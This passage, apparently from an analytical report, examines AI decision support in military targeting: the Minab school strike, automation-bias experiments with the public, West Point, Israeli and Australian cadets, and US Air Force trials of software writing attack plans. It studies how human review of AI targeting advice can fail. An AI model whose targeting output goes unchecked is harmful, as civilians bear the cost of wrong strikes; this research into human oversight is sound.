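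Software might also have caught the error. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want target lists checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, and any mismatch sent to a person for review. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people can. But that speed does not remove bad targets if the military uses it only to find more. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

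O'Connor also reports that former officials think the AI-supported systems largely worked as designed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. That is possible, but it is a judgement about the whole campaign, and the logs from one strike could contradict it.

### Speed and the September hearing

Critics of rapid targeting testified before Congress on 16 September. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. They were probably speaking at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose five listed witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty and Human Rights Watch. None of the five was from the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic, so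 the hearing was better suited to discussing general risks than to establishing what happened at Minab.

Feldstein made the argument about speed most directly when he told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence and that mistakes will follow. Supporters of faster decisions reply that the side that decides fastest has an advantage in war, a view that ABC 17 News also describes. Their argument is strongest when the target is about to move or fire, and much weaker when it is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

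Nobody has published how long any officer spent on the Minab target. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at better evidence, because the database entry would have shown the same military label however long an officer spent rereading it. Five minutes with a recent satellite image might have been enough to notice the sports field.

### Records that could settle the cause

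The competing explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things in the military's records.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Edit history of the database entry for the site | When an analyst last reviewed the building, and what happened to the note about a school |
| Log of the software's warnings | What the warning said, who dismissed it, and how many other targets had one |
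| Maven's activity log, with the questions put to any language model and its answers | Whether software proposed, ranked or described the school |
| Times at which people opened, reviewed and approved the file | How long each review lasted and whether anyone looked at recent images |
| Orders and messages from senior commanders | Whether they waived checks or demanded a certain number of targets |

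If the school was on an approved list before anyone entered it into Maven, a machine recommendation cannot have been the original cause. A log showing that Claude had moved it from the bottom of the list to the top would mean the software played a much more serious role. If an analyst asked for a new check and a commander refused, more time for the analyst would have made no difference. If the approving officer never saw the warning, the design of the screen or the way staff passed on files would be more to blame than CNN's sources suggest.

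It is unclear how many of these records exist. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI. On 29 October 2026, the senior minority-party members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing that would cover the rules for keeping AI-related documents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

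## The aircraft identification experiments with the public and West Point cadets

Two experiments gave people the simple military task of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and recorded each person's first answer before any advice. The researchers therefore knew what people decided without advice, whereas investigators of the Minab strike may never learn what the officers would have decided without their software. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues later gave it to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than comparable members of the public.

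### One trial

Participants first learn to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They then do five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds follow, five easier and five harder. In these, participants see only part of each aircraft and have 10 or 7 seconds to identify it as friendly or enemy. In the harder rounds, they cannot see one of the three features at all.

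After giving a first answer, the participant reads a message with the opinion of a "team member", which is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Some messages say that this adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others say that it is still in testing. The participant then sees their first answer again and gives a final one. In about one round in nine, the participant learns that the team could not make contact, and the first answer stands.

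The researchers wrote the messages themselves, without any algorithm or analyst looking at the pictures, and randomly made about half of them wrong, regardless of label. Always following the adviser would have scored about 50%, no better than guessing. By the usual definition of automation bias, any reliance on such an adviser is excessive. But participants knew only how well tested it supposedly was, so those who believed the label had a good reason to follow the advice.

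### Nine countries and the knowledge curve

Polling firms ran the first study in 2022 with about 1,000 adults in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Because the advice was random, it would have contradicted the first answer about half the time, regardless of the participant's skill. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people switched in nearly half of the rounds in which it disagreed with them. Many had little reason to keep their first answers, since participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, and guessing would have given 50%.

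Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They gave each participant an AI background score between 0 and 1. The score combined two quiz questions, exposure to AI through news or work, and experience with programming and AI products. In their statistical model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with no background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top of the scale.

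The evidence for the falling part of this curve is weak. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and about three-quarters had a background score below 0.31. The model's published coefficients produce the 16% figure only at a score of 1, but the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86, according to the study's summary table. At 0.86 the coefficients produce about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The raw switching rates do rise and fall, but they peak near the average score of 0.22, whereas the model's curve peaks at about 0.42.

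The curve also includes every switch, whether good advice corrected a mistake or bad advice caused one. The higher switching rate in the middle could therefore reflect more automation bias, more willingness to accept corrections, or both.

Another of the study's results is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done poorly in practice and counted the switches that either corrected an error or introduced one. The share that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to switch, although this result also depends on a small number of well-informed participants.

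Participants who got every practice round wrong switched answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The best performers also paid more attention to the label, switching about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. People with below-average trust in AI largely ignored the label. In the full sample, participants followed well-tested humans slightly more than well-tested AI, but followed AI more when the adviser was still in testing. Most of these effects were small. In the AI rounds, the well-tested label raised switching by less than two percentage points, and a harder picture raised it by about three and a half.

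### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets for the West Point study. The 236 who completed the survey (45%) earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age was about 22 in both groups, but 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public group. On a version of the AI background score with slightly different weights, the cadets averaged 0.41 and the public group 0.25.

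The researchers measured automation bias by counting the trials in which a participant switched from their first answer to a wrong answer suggested by the AI. They used only the easier rounds because the pictures in the harder ones did not show enough to verify the advice. Cadets made this error in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

These denominators appear to include every easy round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Four of the nine possible messages were from an AI, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should produce about 524 such rounds, and 702 members of the public about 1,560. Both estimates are close to the published denominators. Participants could follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice was wrong, so including the rounds with correct advice roughly halves the error rates.

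Kahn and colleagues also report a statistical model that covers only trials with wrong AI advice. Adjusted for sex, age, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, the error rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates differ from the first pair of figures mostly because they count only trials with wrong advice, rather than because of the adjustment. If half of the trials had wrong advice, the unadjusted rates would be 7.8% (20 of 258) for cadets and 18.0% (143 of 796) for the public.

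Even these trials include some in which the participant's first answer was wrong and already matched the bad advice. A fairer measure would count only participants whose first answer was right. The article does not give the accuracy of first answers, but the practice scores of 77% for cadets and 52% for the public allow a rough estimate.

| Easy rounds counted | Cadets who switched to the AI's wrong answer | Public who switched to the AI's wrong answer | Type of figure |
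|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | Published |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | Published, adjusted |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice and a correct first answer | about 10% | about 35% | Estimated from practice scores |

The estimates in the last row are probably too low, because people would have made more mistakes under time pressure than in practice. But they show that the cadets' advantage did not result from the choice of denominator. Cadets were right more often at first, which gave them more chances to be misled, and they still made fewer of these errors.

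However, the cadets made only 20 errors in total, and each encountered wrong AI advice in an easy round only about once on average. The 95% confidence interval for their adjusted rate runs from 4.4% to 12.1%, and the public's from 15.0% to 21.3%. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human. They switched in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. They switched in 6.5% of trials with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither factor had a significant effect in the public sample.

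Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's proven reliability. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the label was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, so responding to it could not improve their answers. The result shows that cadets listen to claims about testing, which can protect them in the field only if those claims are true.

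### Aversion and switching rates

The article reports almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to follow correct advice.

The published counts do not support either conclusion. The aversion rates use the same denominators as the 3.9% and 9.0%, so they represent 229 of 516 trials for cadets and 718 of 1,592 for the public. If the AI was right in half of the trials, cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 cases, or 89%, and the public in 718 of about 796, or 90%.

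Such high rates make sense only if the count includes people who already agreed with the advice. A cadet who correctly answers "enemy" and keeps that answer after the AI agrees has not rejected the advice, even though the cadet has not switched. Cadets could reject correct advice only when their first answer was wrong, so 229 rejections would require at least 229 wrong first answers in the 258 trials. They were wrong in only 23% of practice rounds, and a time limit is unlikely to have raised that to 89%. The article's appendix contains the survey questions and extra results, but no rule for coding aversion that would suggest another explanation.

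The practice scores suggest an upper limit on real aversion. If first answers were wrong as often as in practice (23% for cadets and 48% for the public), correct AI advice contradicted cadets in about 59 trials and the public in about 382. Even if everyone had refused every correction, the aversion rates would have been about 11% of all AI-advice trials for cadets and 24% for the public. First answers were probably worse under time pressure than in practice, which would raise both limits. The groups could still differ greatly even though their published rates are nearly equal.

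Rejecting the adviser was also a reasonable policy for someone good at the task. A cadet who was right 77% of the time without advice would have kept that score by ignoring the adviser and fallen to about 50% by always following it. Cadets could not have known this, but it means the experiment cannot show whether they would follow a machine that was better than they were.

The article also gives two different switching rates for each group. In the text, cadets switched in 6.5% of trials and the public in 11.6%. In the tables of descriptive statistics, the rates are about twice as high, at 14% and 23%. Adding rounds without advice to the tables' totals would lower these rates only to about 12% and 20%, so those rounds do not explain the gap.

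The higher figures are more likely to be the plain switching rates, since the public's 23% matches the rate in the full nine-country sample. The lower ones might count only switches to a wrong answer. That would fit the automation bias rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in the easier rounds, if such errors were more common in the harder ones. If so, the cadets' response to the well-tested label would be less reassuring, because the label would have nearly doubled their rate of harmful switches. The article does not explain the discrepancy. With either set of figures, cadets switched about 60% as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups holds even though the rates themselves are unclear.

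### Military education and other explanations

Kahn and colleagues write that their results suggest, but cannot definitively prove, that West Point's training makes appropriate use of AI more likely. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the same results as proof that training works. All cadets learn the basics of AI and take military courses that most civilian students never take. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military as a whole.

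The training was not randomly assigned, so it is only one of several differences between the cadets and the public. Skill at the task is probably the most important of the others. The public's practice score of 52% was close to chance, and the standard deviation of their scores was 0.25, close to the 0.22 that guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer against an adviser described as well tested, unlike a cadet who can match the wing and tail to the guide.

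Practice scores have no significant link to automation bias in the adjusted model, but that does not rule out skill as an explanation. Skilled people's first answers are correct more often, which gives them more opportunities to be misled, but they also have better grounds for keeping each answer. These effects push the error rate in opposite directions and could cancel out in a model that does not separate them. A better analysis would include only trials in which the first answer was correct.

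AI background had no significant effect in the model either. If lessons about AI explained the cadets' advantage, participants who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors, although the model tested only for a steady rise or fall and might have missed a relationship that changes direction. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets know more about AI than the public and are past the point where reliance on it peaks. The cadets' average of 0.41 is well past the peak in the raw data from the nine-country study, but almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve.

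The cadets may also have put more effort into the military task than members of the public did, because they expect to serve as officers and received the survey through their course director. The 45% who volunteered may have been more interested in AI, or more conscientious, than the rest of their class. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments that found automation bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

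The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became much more common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is true, but people's willingness to believe an AI's identification could still have changed. The researchers attribute some of the cadets' higher AI background scores to the later date. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets attend a selective American academy.

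The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise helped considerably, which supports the view that the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft protected them, but even the experts were often misled.

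Teaching people about AI itself has had mixed results. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%, while those whose advice contained none scored 85%. The errors therefore lowered scores despite the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

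Shorter interventions have helped in some settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils in their early teens. Two days later, pupils who had attended asked the AI a follow-up question after a vague prompt 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also wrote somewhat better final answers. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the school timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the habit lasts or that pupils would ask follow-up questions under a seven-second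 time limit.

West Point could test its own training more directly by randomly choosing which cadets take an AI course before the aircraft task and which take it afterwards. The two groups would then match in admission standards, nationality and exposure to current AI tools. The adviser's label would also need to reflect its accuracy. For example, the adviser could be right 90% of the time when labelled well tested and 60% when labelled still in testing. A cadet who identified 77% of aircraft correctly alone should usually defer to the well-tested adviser and resist the one still in testing, and the researchers could count how often each group did so.

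## Decisions to fire: experiments with Israeli soldiers and Australian cadets

Two other research teams had military participants decide whether to attack, not just whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In Israel, 2,015 military personnel judged proposed strikes and were less willing to approve them when the information came from a machine than when it came from intelligence officers. In Australia, 81 officer cadets watched filmed scenes and chose whether to shoot, and computer labels on the screen made no detectable difference to how often they chose correctly. Neither team found the over-reliance that officers described in the reports on Lavender, but their experiments were not well suited to detecting it.

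### Strikes proposed by officers or a machine

The Israeli study is the one Shereshevsky mentioned when he cautioned against assuming automation bias. He ran it with Ryan Shandler, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgia Tech, and Michael Gross, a political scientist at the University of Haifa. They published it in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The project's web page, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a planned experimental survey in which military personnel would assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts in simulated decisions.

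The researchers built a replica of a real advisory system's screen and functions and used it in two experiments. Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Neither summary gives the size of the effect.

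A preference for human sources does not rule out automation bias, because people can rely too much on a machine while relying on humans even more. For example, if 60 of 100 proposed targets are valid, and participants approve 90 of the 100 when an officer proposes them and 80 when a machine does, they favour the officer but still approve at least 20 invalid targets proposed by the machine. Researchers can detect this over-reliance only if they know which proposals should have been approved, as Kahn and colleagues did for the aircraft in their study.

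The Israeli result is therefore compatible with the testimony about Lavender. Officers who approved almost every name from the software might have done the same with names from a human source, particularly if their orders discouraged further checks. The experiment is better evidence against the narrower claim that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine.

The gap may be larger at high levels of civilian harm because officers need to be more certain of the target before approving a strike. Suppose an officer puts military value and civilian harm on one scale, and approves a strike when its value, multiplied by the chance that the target is genuine, exceeds the expected harm. If hitting a genuine target is worth 100, the officer needs to be more than 20% sure when the expected harm is 20, and more than 85% sure when it is 85. This is a simplification, since the law provides no such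 scale and also requires the officer to verify the target.

An officer who thinks human analysts are right 90% of the time and the machine 80% will approve both proposals in the low-harm case but only the analysts' in the high-harm case. The officer trusts the machine equally in both cases, but trusting it slightly less than the analysts affects the decision only when the harm is high. Whether this is algorithm aversion in the sense of a mistake depends on the machine's true accuracy. If the machine is right less often than the analysts, the officer's caution is sensible.

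A reader of the paper, commenting at Schneier on Security, reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An advisory system's effect on the number of strikes may therefore depend partly on who uses it. Participants with greater technological literacy were more certain of their decisions.

### More detail about each target

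When participants received more detailed information, the gap between human and machine sources disappeared. According to the same reader, the added information was three points of source data for each strike, shown in the second experiment. The abstract calls these additions "explainable AI" features, meaning features that help a user see what a recommendation is based on. It reports that they reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's recommendations.

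If only the second experiment included the extra detail, the finding depends on comparing the two experiments, and any other difference between them, such as who took part, could have contributed to the change.

The gap could also have closed in two ways, with very different consequences for civilians. Participants might have approved more of the machine's strikes, or become more demanding and approved fewer of the officers'. Even if approvals of the machine's strikes rose, that alone would not show better judgement, as an invented example illustrates. A machine proposes 100 strikes, of which 80 are valid and 20 are not.

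| What participants see | Valid strikes approved | Invalid strikes approved | Total approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief information | 60 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| More detail, if judgement improves | 75 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| More detail, if only acceptance rises | 65 | 15 | 80 | 30 |

Approvals rise from 70 to 80 in the last two rows. In one, participants use the detail to separate valid from invalid targets and make 20 fewer mistakes. In the other, they make as many mistakes as before, but five more of them are wrongful strikes. Readers could not tell these outcomes apart if a study reported only total approvals.

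The published summaries support the conclusion that detail made participants treat the two sources more alike, but they don't establish that participants became better at rejecting bad targets. Although the abstract's phrase "more thoughtful" suggests better judgement, careful thought can still lead to a wrong decision.

The kind of detail also matters. An officer can compare a recent photograph or an intercepted message with other evidence. A list of the features that raised a target's score shows how the software reached its answer, but the answer can still be wrong. In Gaza, for example, a display could have correctly listed a phone's calls and movements after a militant had given the phone to his brother.

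An officer also can't easily tell what a display leaves out. Another commenter at Schneier on Security, who says he used to work with intelligence analysts, argues that people along the older chain of reporting could double-check information and rate its reliability, but an analyst shown selected inputs cannot tell whether the system has withheld others. For example, three points in favour of a strike may look convincing because the display omits a fourth that counts against it.

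Research outside targeting may help explain the Israeli result. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites earlier work in which people preferred human advice partly because they thought a human's reasoning was easier to understand. Showing soldiers the source data could reduce that advantage. It could also make them care less about whether the advice came from a human or an AI, because they could judge the evidence themselves.

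Other evidence suggests that people's acceptance of AI advice does not always rise with their accuracy. A National Intelligence University (2023) study found that experienced professionals were more accurate at mental tasks when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations. But people who considered themselves experts still engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts were more likely to accept the agent's recommendations about user-interface settings when it presented them differently each time. Changing the presentation can therefore raise acceptance, which is a reason to measure accuracy separately.

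Studies of AI explanations in general have had mixed results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) and *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) both report benefits. The 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no measurable difference on average. An explanation probably helps most when it makes an error easy to notice. A targeting experiment could test this by giving some participants a detailed file with a visible flaw, such as an address two years out of date, and counting how many reject the strike.

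### Twelve filmed scenes

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra studied software that draws boxes around objects on a screen and labels them. The Australian Army's research scheme funded the study. The experiment was built around decisions with a known correct answer. The researchers themselves added the labels to the experiment's films, imitating those of a commercial product called Athena AI.

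Each participant played a gunner controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint. The gunner had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where civilians also carried weapons. The briefing allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

In half of the scenes, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, dressed in military or civilian clothing. In the other half, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The screen showed a correct label, an incorrect label or none. Shooting was the correct decision only if the person produced a weapon. Combining these features gave 24 scenes of about 20 seconds, and each cadet saw 12 of them in random order.

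The first round, in August 2024, had 54 participants, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so in September they darkened and blurred the films and showed them to 27 other cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

| Label on the screen | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
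| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper reports these percentages for the cabin scenes alone, but they match its totals for all the scenes. With blurred footage, cadets did best when the label was wrong, probably by chance. If the 27 cadets' 324 decisions were split evenly between the three kinds of label, the difference between correct and incorrect labels is three decisions.

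Blurring the footage might be expected to make the labels more useful, but the two groups also differed in year of study and ethics training, which weakens the comparison between rounds. In the second group, 44% were in their second year at the academy, compared with none of the first group. Only 33% of the second group had completed an introductory course in military ethics, compared with 57% of the first.

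### The size of effect the study could have missed

"No statistically significant effect" means that chance could explain the differences, but labels could still have an effect. For the cabin scenes in clear footage, the statistical model's coefficient for correct labels was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. The standard error indicates how far the estimate would typically move if the team repeated the experiment with other cadets, so the result leaves room for an effect in either direction.

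A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.41 to 0.41. The paper codes an incorrect label as −1 and a correct one as 1, so replacing one with the other is a change of two units, which doubles the range to between −0.82 and 0.82.

The model's coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of a correct decision divided by the chance of a wrong one. A coefficient of 0.82 multiplies the odds by about 2.3, and a coefficient of −0.82 divides them by the same amount.

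In one cabin scene, where a person in military clothing held a camera, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 32% when the label was incorrect. The interval allows a correct label to raise that chance to about 52% or lower it to about 17%. The best estimate is no change, but the study could have missed an effect that would matter to an army, such as a label that prevented a shooting in one of every five such encounters.

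Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical concern about this kind of software is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded. They limit the finding to fairly simple scenes and call for more research. That is reasonable, but the interval is too wide to dismiss the concern yet, and their pilot study had suggested that labels did have some influence.

### Why cadets might ignore the labels

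In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. Participants could also see the scene for themselves, and people often trust their own eyes over second-hand information.

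Ignoring the labels was also a good policy, because about half of the labels cadets saw were incorrect. In a choice between shooting and holding fire, such advice is no better than guessing at random. The experiment therefore shows little about whether cadets would follow a reliable system, a limitation it shares with the West Point study.

Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, even when later labels were correct. This resembles algorithm aversion, but the cadets were right to lose trust in this system. For future experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest labels that are right 80% of the time, which would show whether people regain trust in a system that is usually right.

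The cadets' accounts suggest that the labels had more influence than the results show. With clear footage, cadets said in 52% of responses about correct labels that the label had no effect on their decision. With blurred footage, they more often said that labels had affected them, for better or worse, and they reported a negative effect in 45% of responses about incorrect labels. A label can distract or worry someone without changing their decision, and people can misjudge what influenced them. Cadets remained highly confident when their decisions were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

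### Shots at people with cameras

The object in the person's hand affected decisions far more than the label. In the cabin scenes with clear footage and an incorrect label, the model predicted a correct decision 94% of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle and 32% when the same person held a camera. The researchers attribute this to the unusual shape of the camera, which they chose because soldiers and software will both encounter unfamiliar objects in war.

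The paper nevertheless concludes that cadets hesitated to fire. It reports that, when the footage was clear, they held fire in 96.1% of the cases where they should have and shot in 68.9% of the cases where they should have. Those figures conflict with the model, in which cadets almost always shot people carrying rifles and often shot people carrying cameras.

The percentages make sense if they describe the decisions cadets took, so that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct. With the overall score of 77.6%, this implies that the 54 cadets fired about 440 times in 648 trials. Their main error was firing too readily, since they shot at someone holding a camera or phone about 137 times and failed to shoot an armed person only about eight times.

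Many cadets did not recognise the camera in the cabin scenes, so a label they had reason to trust could have prevented a wrongful shooting. Cadets' confidence in what they saw protected them from some false labels, but it may also have led them to disregard correct ones when they had misread the scene.

### Differences from wartime targeting

The Israeli and Australian studies are hard to combine because they gave participants different evidence and measured different things.

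| | Israeli study | Australian study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,015 military personnel | 81 officer cadets, four of whom had combat experience |
| Evidence | Target information on a replica of an advisory system | A 20-second film of the scene |
| Main comparison | Human officers or a machine as the source | Correct, incorrect or no label |
| Main result measured | Willingness to approve the strike | Whether the decision to shoot or hold fire was correct |

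The Australian cadets could compare a label with what they saw. An officer approving a strike on a distant house often has only the file, which may contain the software's conclusions alongside the evidence for them. The Israeli task is closer to the officer's situation, but the Australian study measures mistakes better because its researchers knew who was armed.

The Israeli participants also knew whether an officer or a machine had supplied the information. The Washington Post reported that senior Israeli commanders did not always know this during the war in Gaza. Soldiers who distrust machines cannot act on that distrust if they are not told that the information came from one.

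In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs them. A commander might reject many of the software's proposals and still never consider a target, or a reason for restraint, that the software left out. Neither experiment measures this influence, because participants in both began with a target already chosen for them.

Weeks of repeated approvals could change behaviour in either direction. The Australian cadets saw about eight labels each, roughly half of them wrong. If labels were right 99% of the time, 92% of people would see eight in a row without a mistake, and many might stop checking. The cadets could also notice errors as they watched, whereas an officer who approves a strike from a file may never learn that the target was wrong, and can come to trust the system as a result.

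The experiments also lacked the time pressure and fatigue of an operation. Some cadets found the 20-second scenes too long and felt no urgency, and the session lasted only about 20 minutes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that people with less time might rely more on the labels. Survey participants who reject a strike have no superior asking why their unit has fallen behind its daily target. The article in War on the Rocks warns that operational pressure increasingly leads people to treat human judgement as a bottleneck to remove. Under that pressure, an officer might approve a proposal despite distrusting the machine.

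Finally, nobody died because of a participant's answer, which could matter for what Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call "moral buffering", or deferring to a machine partly to feel less guilt if the decision goes wrong. If moral buffering had been the strongest influence on the Israeli participants, they should have preferred the machine's advice when the expected civilian harm was high. They did the opposite, but a simulated strike gives people little guilt to avoid. Participants may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them, as one commenter at Schneier on Security suggested. The Australian team recommends telling future participants more about the stakes, to see whether they then rely more on AI or use it to shift the blame.

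## The US Air Force trials of machine-written attack plans

Participants in the Israeli and Australian experiments judged targets that someone else had already chosen. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of software that helps with the next steps, up to writing a full plan of attack. It called the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The software was much faster than people in all three trials, and in the third the best software also produced a far larger share of workable plans. Officials have published figures for the speed and quality of the plans, but none for how well officers chose among them.

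### Three linked decisions

The trials follow the Transformational Model, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed for the Air Force in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model divides command and control into 52 separate decisions. Thirteen of these belong to battle management, which means directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Each 2025 trial covered one decision, and each decision feeds into the next: what to do about an object, which weapon or other capability to use, and what course of action to follow. A course of action is a proposed plan for which forces do what, when and by what route. A plan for a bomber might add tankers, surveillance aircraft and a cyberattack on air defences.

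| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Task | Recommend actions to take on an object | Match weapons to targets | Write full courses of action |
| Software teams | Four companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team |
| Military participants | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
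| Reported speed | Average decision time fell seven-fold | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes |
| Reported quality | Errors on a par with people's | Errors comparable to people's; one company's output about 70% valid | Best software 97% valid; people typically 48% |

Each trial lasted about two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools while programmers watched. The programmers then wrote software, tested it in repeated simulations and revised it as the battle managers commented. The final demonstrations in the second trial compared people working without the software with people using it. Henley's official press release, *Air Force experiments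 with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, lists the measures as speed, quantity and quality.

This order favours the software, because the aided run comes after days of practice. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that the second scenario in the first trial was similar but not identical to the first scenario. That stops people from repeating remembered answers, but they could still have become better at the task. Starting half of the crews with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

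The public figures come from press releases and interviews rather than a technical report. They leave out how many plans the judges scored and what counted as valid.

### More options and more mistakes

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the first trial, reported its results. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), he said the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. He described its errors as "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, the number of mistakes still rose with the output, as it would for a staff that used Maven to approve more targets.

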